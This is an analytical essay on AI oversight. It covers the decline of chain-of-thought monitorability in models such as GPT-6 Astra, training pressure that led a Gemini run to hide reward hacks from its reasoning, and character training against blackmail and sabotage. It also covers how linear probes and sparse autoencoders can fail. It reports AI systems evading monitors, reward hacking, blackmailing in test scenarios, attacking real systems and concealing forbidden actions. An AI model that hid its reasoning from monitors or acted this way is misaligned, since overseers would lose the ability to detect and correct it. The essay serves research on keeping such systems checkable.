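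In tests where OpenAI told the models to evade oversight, Astra was considerably better at it than Sol, particularly against monitors that could read only the chain of thought.

The card measures controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Each task combines an exam-style problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The instructions are harmless, but a model that can follow them while still solving the problem might also be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Short chains are easier to control than long ones, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. The table gives OpenAI's results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, with the odds (successes per failure) added.

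| Model | Chains that followed the instruction | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

The jump to Astra is by far the larger of the two in percentage points, but in odds the rise was about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and eightfold from Sol to Astra. Odds are arguably the fairer measure, since a gain of the same number of points means something different at 1.7% than at 60.9%. Measured in odds, Astra continued a steep climb that began with Sol, and the reports about recurrent depth concern only Astra. But three models make a very short series, and recurrent depth could still have contributed to the latest rise.

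The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems without a chain of thought, meaning how long the problems it can solve this way would take a person. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the result as roughly 30 minutes, when he would have expected five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability. The institute warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It also had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

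OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the danger may largely be limited to harmful tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. Mowshowitz thinks this is too reassuring, because a model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and leave only the incriminating parts out of its chain of thought. This seems right, since the model would only need to do the incriminating parts silently, and they may be much smaller than the whole task.

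### Why monitorability fell

Tomek Korbak, who had co-led the 2025 position paper and was by then at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to changes in architecture or training directly on the chain of thought. His team had found that controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. They had also found that controllability correlated closely with the ability to reason silently across several generations of models.

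Mowshowitz accepts that intelligence explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The decline was larger than earlier trends implied, and as far as he knows nobody predicted it. At least one architectural change, recurrent depth, also tends to cause a decline. OpenAI may also have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, and Astra's pretraining data may have contained many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' thoughts. He also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model would have some reason to keep its reasoning from being read.

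Only OpenAI could run the experiments needed to settle this, such as training the same model with and without looping. The odds in the table are some evidence against a special explanation for controllability. If contamination didn't inflate the mathematics result, it is evidence for a special explanation for silent reasoning.

OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying of the two, as Mowshowitz says. A company can undo an architectural choice, or agree with its competitors not to make it, but it can hardly agree to stop making its models more capable while it keeps selling better ones. If capability alone caused the decline, he expects chain-of-thought monitoring to stop working within about a year unless researchers find a way to improve it.

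### Losing readable reasoning without a new paradigm

Pachocki also thinks OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, and none of the three causes in the essay is architectural. First, models now work in more complicated settings, where their reasoning is mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they leave alone. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

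OpenAI examined these causes more systematically in its November study of the model lifecycle. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the researchers used two proxies: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. They looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models affect these proxies.

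The measure for pretraining is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty, −log *p*. An average penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity after pretraining was associated with better silent reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could instead increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

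A plausible reason for the link with perplexity is that human text leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A textbook, for example, may state a problem and give the answer on the next line. A network that can work out the answer without writing out the steps will predict that line better, so training rewards this ability. If this is right, predicting text well and reasoning without writing are partly the same skill, and developers could not improve one without improving the other.

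draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released perplexity scores for their pretrained models, so outsiders could begin to estimate how much silent ability to expect from the next one.

The evidence on reinforcement learning has changed direction within a year. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models and reported that the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their chains of thought. More reinforcement learning was associated with less control, and one small open model trained on mathematics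 lost more than 90% of its score during training. Six months later, Astra's control was rising as its reinforcement learning continued.

The small model was trained only on mathematics, while Astra was trained in settings with many tools and other agents, so Pachocki's first cause may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the trend did not continue into the next generation of models, and a five-year plan based on the reassuring March result would have needed rewriting by the autumn.

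An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the losses can add up. Suppose that 80% of the harmful things a model might do require written reasoning, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and 40% of the rest, where the model writes only from habit. It catches

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%

of the total. Now suppose better pretraining halves the share that requires writing. The monitor is as good as ever, but it catches

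0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 62%.

If the model also mostly stops writing out its reasoning when it doesn't need to, so that the monitor catches only 10% of the cases that don't require writing, the total falls to 44%. This could happen without any change to the architecture, the training order or the data centres.

Schulz's two-step safety case would fail even earlier, because every improvement in silent reasoning makes its first step harder. That step can fail while the model still writes long, honest and readable chains of thought for every difficult task.

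Readable reasoning is at risk even before a new paradigm arrives, according to the evidence from Astra and the lifecycle study. The UK AI Security Institute's tracking of models before release also supports this. The common sorting is correct that full latent reasoning would destroy this component, but it implies that the component is safe until then.

Continual learning and collectives threaten components that are supposed to be sturdier, but they could give a monitor more to read, as long as the notes and messages were in English. However, developers would want to train the members of a collective to communicate well, and Pachocki says that this kind of supervision is blurring the boundary.

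### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers can also spoil the chain of thought by grading it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run whose reward depended partly on the visible reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Google checked it for reward hacking, which means getting the score without properly doing the task.

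During training, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. If actual hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

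Developers can put training pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI has admitted to doing so by grading chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. Mowshowitz reports a similar accident at Anthropic and suggests it may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

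Korbak and colleagues describe less direct routes. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to give answers that look good may change the reasoning too. A developer might also use a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks, and over many training runs this would favour models whose flaws the monitor had missed.

Measurement also tends to come late. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Stronger models released since then have scored lower, which complicates the claim that control simply grows with capability.

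### Whether latent reasoning will take over

Astra has sharpened the experts' dispute over latent reasoning without resolving it.

People who expect opaque reasoning to take over point mainly to competition. Written English is a slow way for a computer to think, and Kahn notes that many businesses already complain about what the best models cost to run. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Greenblatt sees a natural progression from models doing a little of their reasoning opaquely to doing nearly all of it that way. The researcher Alex Mallen thinks this could happen within months or years. Models that reasoned opaquely for long periods would probably develop concepts that people don't have, and groups of them might start communicating in the same internal form. By then, a company would find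 it very expensive to go back to English.

Sceptics answer that researchers have known about looped transformers for years, yet no one has put one into a frontier model. One sceptic, xuan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a modest amount of looping to adding some extra layers. The same sceptic would worry if a model did the equivalent of about 100 passes before writing a single token, but thinks that is quite unlikely because such a model would be hard to train.

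The difficulty is real, though it applies more to full latent reasoning than to looping. Pretraining a transformer is efficient because the network can process every token of a passage at once. Looping preserves this, since running the layers twice takes about twice the computation. With full latent reasoning, each step would need the activations from the step before, so the network would have to work through a 1,000-token passage in order and would lose most of the benefit of chips built for parallel processing. But a developer might avoid the problem by pretraining a model in the ordinary way and teaching it to reason in activations afterwards, using far less data.

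Safety concerns could also keep companies from adopting latent reasoning. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the harm from a given amount of misalignment grows with capability. Mowshowitz thinks careless developers would run into the same bottleneck, because few customers want a system that nobody can check. This is true of customers who have already been harmed, but the savings from latent reasoning would be immediate, while the harm might take years to become visible.

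A moderate increase in looping looks likely, since one leading company has apparently found it worthwhile and the drawbacks are manageable. It is much less clear whether models will stop reasoning in text altogether by 2030. This uncertainty matters less than it seems for a near-term plan, because the plan can fail well before that point. In the example of the 1,000-step task, a tenfold increase in depth is enough for the model to do without writing, and a model that uses its layers better would need a smaller increase.

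### Whether it was ever strong enough to be a main safeguard

Some of the strongest reasons for doubting chain-of-thought monitoring come from the people who promoted it. The 2025 position paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" presents monitoring as an additional layer of safety. It warns that models may learn to override their habit of thinking aloud, and that a benign-looking transcript could give developers a false sense of security. Hobbhahn's plan keeps control as a fallback. OpenAI gives monitoring a larger role. Pachocki calls it the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment training has worked.

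Critics can argue that relying on readable reasoning was a poor choice from the start. It was a side effect of how transformers work, and no one designed it to hold up against a deceptive model. It becomes less reliable as models improve, so it works least well for the systems that most need monitoring. It also depends on every developer avoiding practices that are commercially attractive or easy to adopt by mistake.

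Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI bases important evidence of Astra's good alignment on what monitors found in its chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, a drop in the number of alarming passages could mean either that Astra has better intentions or that it writes less about them. The same document reports both the improvement in alignment and the reason to trust part of it less. Tests of Astra's behaviour don't have this problem, though they have others.

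The best defense of monitoring chains of thought is that nothing else has been as useful. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, thinks that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative signal that overseers currently have, and among the most persuasive to the people who must decide whether to act. They think that watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and that methods for reading activations aren't yet mature enough to provide the rest.

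Both sides can be right, because a safeguard and a source of evidence have to meet different standards. A safeguard has to work even in the worst case, when a model is trying to get past it. Evidence can be useful even if it is incomplete. A single transcript in which a model plainly plans to deceive its developers is informative even if many other such plans were never written down, whereas a thousand clean transcripts may show very little. A plan that uses readable reasoning to discover problems while models still produce it is therefore much easier to justify than one that treats the absence of alarming text as permission to proceed.

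OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that alignment holds up, but it hasn't said where the limit is. Developers could also accept trade-offs to keep reasoning legible, as Hobbhahn proposed, or try to make it legible again. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use both the reasoning text and the network's activations.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a repair that works on the text alone. They add a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, *I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*C*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. If a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it,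 there is one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If reading its reasoning lets an observer predict the outcome with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

The method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor in the training loop, so it doesn't train the model to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by compressing it or by training the model against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But these models were built for the experiment and are very different from Astra, and reasoning can predict what a model will do without revealing why. The method might well slow the loss of monitorability that comes with better pretraining and reinforcement learning. It would do little for a model that had stopped reasoning in text,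 since the reward could at most teach the model to accurately report a decision it had already made outside the text.

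## Training a model's character and values

If overseers can no longer read a model's intentions, safety depends more on whether those intentions are good. Character training is meant to give a model values, such as honesty and a willingness to be switched off, that it keeps in situations its developers never thought of. The common view is that this training would not survive a change in how AI is built.

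### Selecting a character

To predict the next line of an argument on a web forum, a model has to keep track of who is angry, what each person wants and how they write. Pretraining on enormous amounts of such text therefore teaches it to imitate many kinds of people, along with fictional characters and machines. At this stage it will continue a blackmailer's letters as readily as a saint's. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. The assistant is one more character, but the model plays it almost all the time after this training.

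Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this account at length, while crediting the idea to earlier writers. All three are researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Stated formally, *the persona selection model* has four premises:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a range of characters, or personas, some more probable than others. The range includes many versions of the assistant, from helpful to manipulative.
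2. Later training shifts these probabilities. Each example counts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.
3. The result is still a range of possible assistants, so the conversation so far affects which one the user gets.
4. The assistant's traits largely determine what the whole system does.

The second premise explains some odd results. Researchers fine-tuned a model to slip security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. People who sabotage code are more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant. The same training didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, since a helpful assistant would also write it on request. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century and said there were 38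 US states.

A critic commenting on *the persona selection model* objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result about code just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, few of whom are malicious, so a model that merely became careless would have fitted too. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones nine to one, and a malicious one is 2.5 times as likely to write any given example. After *n* independent examples, the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than careless are

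(1/9) × 2.5ⁿ,

or about 0.28 after one example and about 1,060 after ten. With thousands of examples, the base rate hardly matters. The dispute is then about whether each example looks more like malice than carelessness. One of the post's authors thought the examples did, while the critic thought many of them looked like ordinary sloppy code. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule this neatly either. The critic also wanted predictions made in advance, which is a fair request, since most of the evidence is older than the post.

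Researchers have also found the activation pattern associated with the assistant in models that have only been pretrained, which suggests that later training selects this character rather than creating it.

The fourth premise is the least secure. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes. Although the model was continuing the user's words rather than the assistant's, 88% of the time it chose the side of the coin that led to the task Claude likes, and 1% of the time it chose the other side. Across 50 variants of the experiment, the same network before post-training typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. Some of Claude's preferences evidently affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing, so a complete understanding of the assistant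 might not be enough to predict the system.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has used this account to fix a specific fault. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes used blackmail in a fictional scenario. In the scenario, an AI reads company emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour mostly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of which was science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, it behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

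The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptations like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
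| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour in nearly identical situations made surprisingly little difference. Training on replies that explained the choice worked much better. Data in which the AI only advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as the largest dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

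They also ran a broader automated audit, covering many kinds of misbehaviour that the training hadn't targeted. The model trained on advice did best on the audit overall. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the audit score, so it removed a warning sign without making the model much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

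Anthropic's statement of values for Claude is *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AIs behaved well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The models learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as chats.

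The benefits lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it didn't test whether a good character survives rewards for bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

Training a model on descriptions of its intended values can also change what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a developer's specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned the models. Two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. The second premise implies this, since the same evidence should lead to different conclusions from different starting points.

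*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is much less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who also co-wrote the persona account, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

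The two publications conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalised badly, and they had no systematic evidence about how their better methods would work on larger models. Lindsey's statement comes from a post about research priorities, not a controlled experiment, but it is more recent, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own training. Together, the publications suggest that character training can generalise well, but that developers can't yet rely on it as a safeguard, even if the way AI is built stays the same.

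### Far more reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons for expecting a model's goal-seeking to belong to its assistant character. First, training after pretraining may teach a network little that is fundamentally new, and mostly draw out abilities it already has. A network that can already imitate many people pursuing many goals has little need to learn goal-seeking again. Second, playing a character is a simple way for the network to give the answers that developers reward, because almost all assistant training consists of conversations in which a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly have given those answers.

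Both reasons could weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn new kinds of goal-seeking, and the tasks may stop suiting a human-like character. If a company trained a model to run hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings, for example, the network would have no suitable character to adapt, because no person in the pretraining text ever did such a job. Reward alone can produce goal-seeking in a system that has nothing like a human character. DeepMind's game-playing systems learned chess, shogi and Go from random starting weights, with no human games to copy.

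It isn't clear how much current models learn after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find their account any less useful that year. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only their impression of a single year, and they find it plausible that the account will become much less useful.

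A character could also change gradually without anything replacing it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model starts out with the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training for success on long tasks then changes its concept of honesty until it no longer counts a convenient misstatement as a lie. Goals it first adopted to be helpful, such as acquiring resources, become goals in their own right. A commenter defending this scenario said that the assistant remains throughout, though the term "assistant" becomes increasingly misleading. A researcher who co-wrote the persona account asked whether the assistant would therefore resemble the characters in the pretraining text less and less. If so, all four premises could describe the model accurately at first and become steadily less accurate, with no obvious point at which its developers should stop relying on them.

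### Agency learned before world knowledge

A system that learned to pursue goals before it read human text wouldn't satisfy even the first premise. Steven Byrnes studies a possible AI of this general kind, which he calls brain-like. It would learn mainly from reward, use a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions, and choose the action with the best predicted result.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that brain-like artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie and cheat whenever that served its goals. An AI that could found a company and run it for years wouldn't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes sees only two workable explanations for its success. Either it imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that bring about the results it wants. Byrnes thinks language models owe their abilities almost entirely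 to imitation, and most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. In his view, brain-like AI would instead search for whatever works, so if developers punished it for lying, it would learn to avoid getting caught.

When a language model predicts what a kind person would write next, that prediction becomes its reply. Byrnes points out that brains don't directly turn predictions of what someone else will say into speech. A brain-like AI would presumably treat a prediction of how a kind person would act as just another fact about the world, which it could use to help that person or to take advantage of them. So it might understand human values well without having them.

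Human brains also learn from reward, but most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave humans, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.

Another reply is that developers could keep starting with imitation of humans. A commenter suggests that a language model could become strongly goal-directed through further training and still have fairly human goals, because it began by imitating humans. It might even learn by imitation how people invent things without being ruthless. Byrnes doubts this, because a model may be good at imitating Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how Joe learns during that month. If models can't copy this process, they will need another way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks only goal-directed search can do that over long periods.

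Byrnes has good reason to say the starting point would be missing, since a system that never learned to act by imitating people has no human characters to select from. It is less certain that the system would be ruthless, because that depends largely on what the reward measures. For example, developers could have a trustworthy language model judge each action against written values, though the system might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to keep pretraining as the first step, because human text is a cheap source of ability.

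Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm, but thinks ruthlessness would also be the default if someone made language models superintelligent by having them rely on goal-directed search. The second route is the more immediate concern for near-term plans. Hobbhahn's plan already assumes a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Values that shift after release

Continual learning mainly threatens the third premise. A conversation can already change which assistant the user gets, and enough bad examples in a prompt can make a model far more willing to comply with harmful requests. Memory that lasts for months would work like a very long conversation, so an assistant that spent a year helping a dishonest business might collect a lot of evidence that it is the sort of character who helps with fraud.

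A developer could find and delete that evidence if it were in a text file, but if the weights had changed, there might be nothing so specific to delete. Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box, making discoveries for the equivalent of thousands of years. Over time, what they had learned from humans would matter less, and whatever process decided which new ideas to keep would matter more.

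Those centuries could pass quickly. Hobbhahn's median forecast has at least 10,000 automated researchers at work in 2028. If they pooled what they learned, they would gain 10,000 years of experience in one year. This calculation exaggerates the drift, because experience gained in parallel isn't the same as a long history in which each generation builds on the last. But during a plan that covers only three calendar years, models could still have more than three years' worth of experience in which to change.

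A developer could repeat the character training at intervals, or mix examples of good conduct into everything the system learns. Either would be a form of re-fitting. The repairs would have to keep pace with the learning, and with many copies in use, each copy might need different repairs.

### What would carry over

Some of these methods don't obviously depend on a human-like character. In one form of honesty training, a model finishes a task and then reports whether it broke any rules, and its reward for the report depends only on whether the report is true. This could work on any system that can answer questions, if the developer knows the truth often enough to grade the answers. Byrnes's point about lying applies here too, since the system might learn to be honest only about things the developer can check.

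Developers can also add examples of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Tice and others in which a larger share of text about benign AI made the finished assistant behave better, while more text about malign AI made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues think the constitution serves a similar purpose, because it describes a kind of character that hardly exists in fiction, such as one comfortable with being switched off or having many copies. Developers could use this method on any system that learns from a large body of data, but the effect depends on the system applying what it reads about AIs to itself.

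Four parts of character training can therefore have different fates. The table shows the most likely outcome for each under the three changes.

| Part | Far more reinforcement learning | Agency before world knowledge | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account of values | Works unchanged | Works unchanged as a standard | Works unchanged |
| Training data | Works after re-fitting | Keeps only its purpose | Works after re-fitting |
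| Training method | Works after re-fitting | Keeps only its purpose | Works after re-fitting, if repeated |
| Resulting character | May fail unnoticed | Never forms | May fail unnoticed |

Anthropic's constitution is the most durable part of this approach, because a developer can judge any system's conduct against it, however the system learned to behave. Anthropic also allows anyone to use it without permission. But Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. That expectation must hold for the constitution to work as training material, but not for it to serve as a standard of conduct. Even now, the constitution doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models.

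The data and the method could survive a large increase in reinforcement learning, but developers would need new examples set in the new tasks. Language models could write most of these examples, as they did for Kutasov and colleagues. Finding out what works would take longer, because the researchers can't fully explain why even the choice between documents and chats made a difference. A system that learned agency first would still need good values, but developers would have to instil them another way.

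If developers used the old method anyway, they might not notice that it had failed. In the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so a quiz on its contents gave some indication of how a model would behave. An agency-first system could get full marks on that quiz while treating the constitution only as a description of what its overseers like to hear. Current models already show a slight gap between knowing these values and adopting them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answers somewhat differently when researchers ask what Claude thinks than when they ask what "you" think.

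A model's character does not carry over even between today's models, because developers train it again for each one. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyzes 300,000 conversations to compare the values expressed by different Claude models, each of which had slightly different character training. A near-term plan therefore needs a method that can produce a good character repeatedly, and tests to check whether it has done so. If models kept learning after release, developers would also have to keep testing them.

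## Reading a model's internals

A model computes far more than it writes down, so if its written reasoning stops revealing its intentions, overseers can still record its activations and try to work out what they represent. Researchers fit each tool for doing this to one particular network, so they already have to fit new tools to every new model. The common view that a new architecture would make today's methods useless is therefore right only if an unfamiliar kind of network would make that work much harder.

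### Three ways to read activations

A linear probe is the simplest tool. To build one that detects deception, researchers collect a few thousand passages, label each one honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer. Each passage gives a list of numbers *x*, perhaps 10,000 of them. Gradient descent then finds a second list *w*, and a single number *b*, so that the score

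*s* = *w*·*x* + *b*

is high for deceptive passages and low for honest ones. (*w*·*x* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. In effect, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the model has moved in that direction.

Probes take almost no extra compute to run, because the model has to compute *x* anyway. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of papers from January 2026, describes probes that detected harmful content at least as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect reward hacking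 in real time.

A probe may work only on inputs like those in its training examples. In the same round-up, probes that averaged the activations over a whole text missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. If a document of 50,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones, those contribute only 0.1% of the average. A redesigned probe, which averaged over ten tokens at a time and took the highest result, missed 3%. The model was the same in both cases, so a probe can fail even when the way AI is built has not changed.

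Probes find only what researchers have examples of. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to list everything a layer represents, without any labels. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes it as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that encourages sparsity, meaning that most of its middle layer is zero at any moment. The first layer converts the activations *x* into a list of features *f*, usually much longer than *x*, and the second tries to rebuild *x* from them. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

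‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where no feature can be negative. The first term punishes inaccurate copies and the second punishes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. In one early experiment, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The features come without names. People or language models have to name them by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

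The third tool is a language model that translates activations into English. Researchers take an activation from the model they are studying and insert it into the translator's input in place of a word. They train the translator on questions whose answers they know, such as what the original text was about. They can then ask questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. In another design, which needs no questions, one model describes the activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. With either design, the translator's output may be fluent but wrong.

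The translator is often a copy of the model under study, which may give it an advantage in understanding the activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests for a similar advantage by comparing an observer that shares the model's weights with larger, unrelated models trained on the same data. These observers answer questions about the model's behaviour and don't simply decode single activations. If the unrelated models can do as well, an overseer could keep one trusted observer and use it on several kinds of AI.

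### What a new network breaks

A probe trained on an old network fails on a new one because pretraining starts from random weights, so even two networks of the same design can represent deception in different directions. Autoencoders and translators trained on the old network fail for the same reason.

With a new architecture, researchers also have to work out where to attach the tool. In a transformer, they choose a layer and a token. A state-space model also has a running summary of all its input so far, and a looped transformer has a separate activation for every pass through the same layer. The information overseers want could be in any of these places.

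| Tool | What it depends on | What researchers can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One layer of one set of weights; labelled examples | The examples, if the new system reads text |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer of one set of weights; names for its features | The training recipe |
| Activation translator | One set of weights; often questions with known answers | The questions and perhaps the translator, after more training |

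The computation needed for re-fitting varies enormously. Once researchers have the labelled examples and the recorded activations, an ordinary computer can fit a linear probe in minutes. Sparse autoencoders need much more. Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 of them that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its small Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much computation as training the nine-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The same share of a billion-dollar training run would be $150 million, though a developer could save most of that by covering only a few layers. These figures are for a familiar architecture. With a new one, researchers would first have to find out where to look and then whether they could trust what they found, which would probably take longer than the computing.

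### Whether useful computation is sparse

The argument that these methods will carry over depends more on what the world is like than on how transformers work. Any general AI knows far more than it needs at a given moment, so only a small part of it should be active, and a few active parts are easier to understand than thousands. Different systems that learn about the same world should also form similar concepts, which researchers could translate into ones they already know.

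The evidence for sparsity comes mostly from neurons. A neuron is a unit in a transformer layer. It responds to the activations it receives, then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the strength of its response, to the activations that later layers use. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's average prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%. They left one other group, which handles every token, intact, so the share of neurons kept was somewhat higher than 7.8%.

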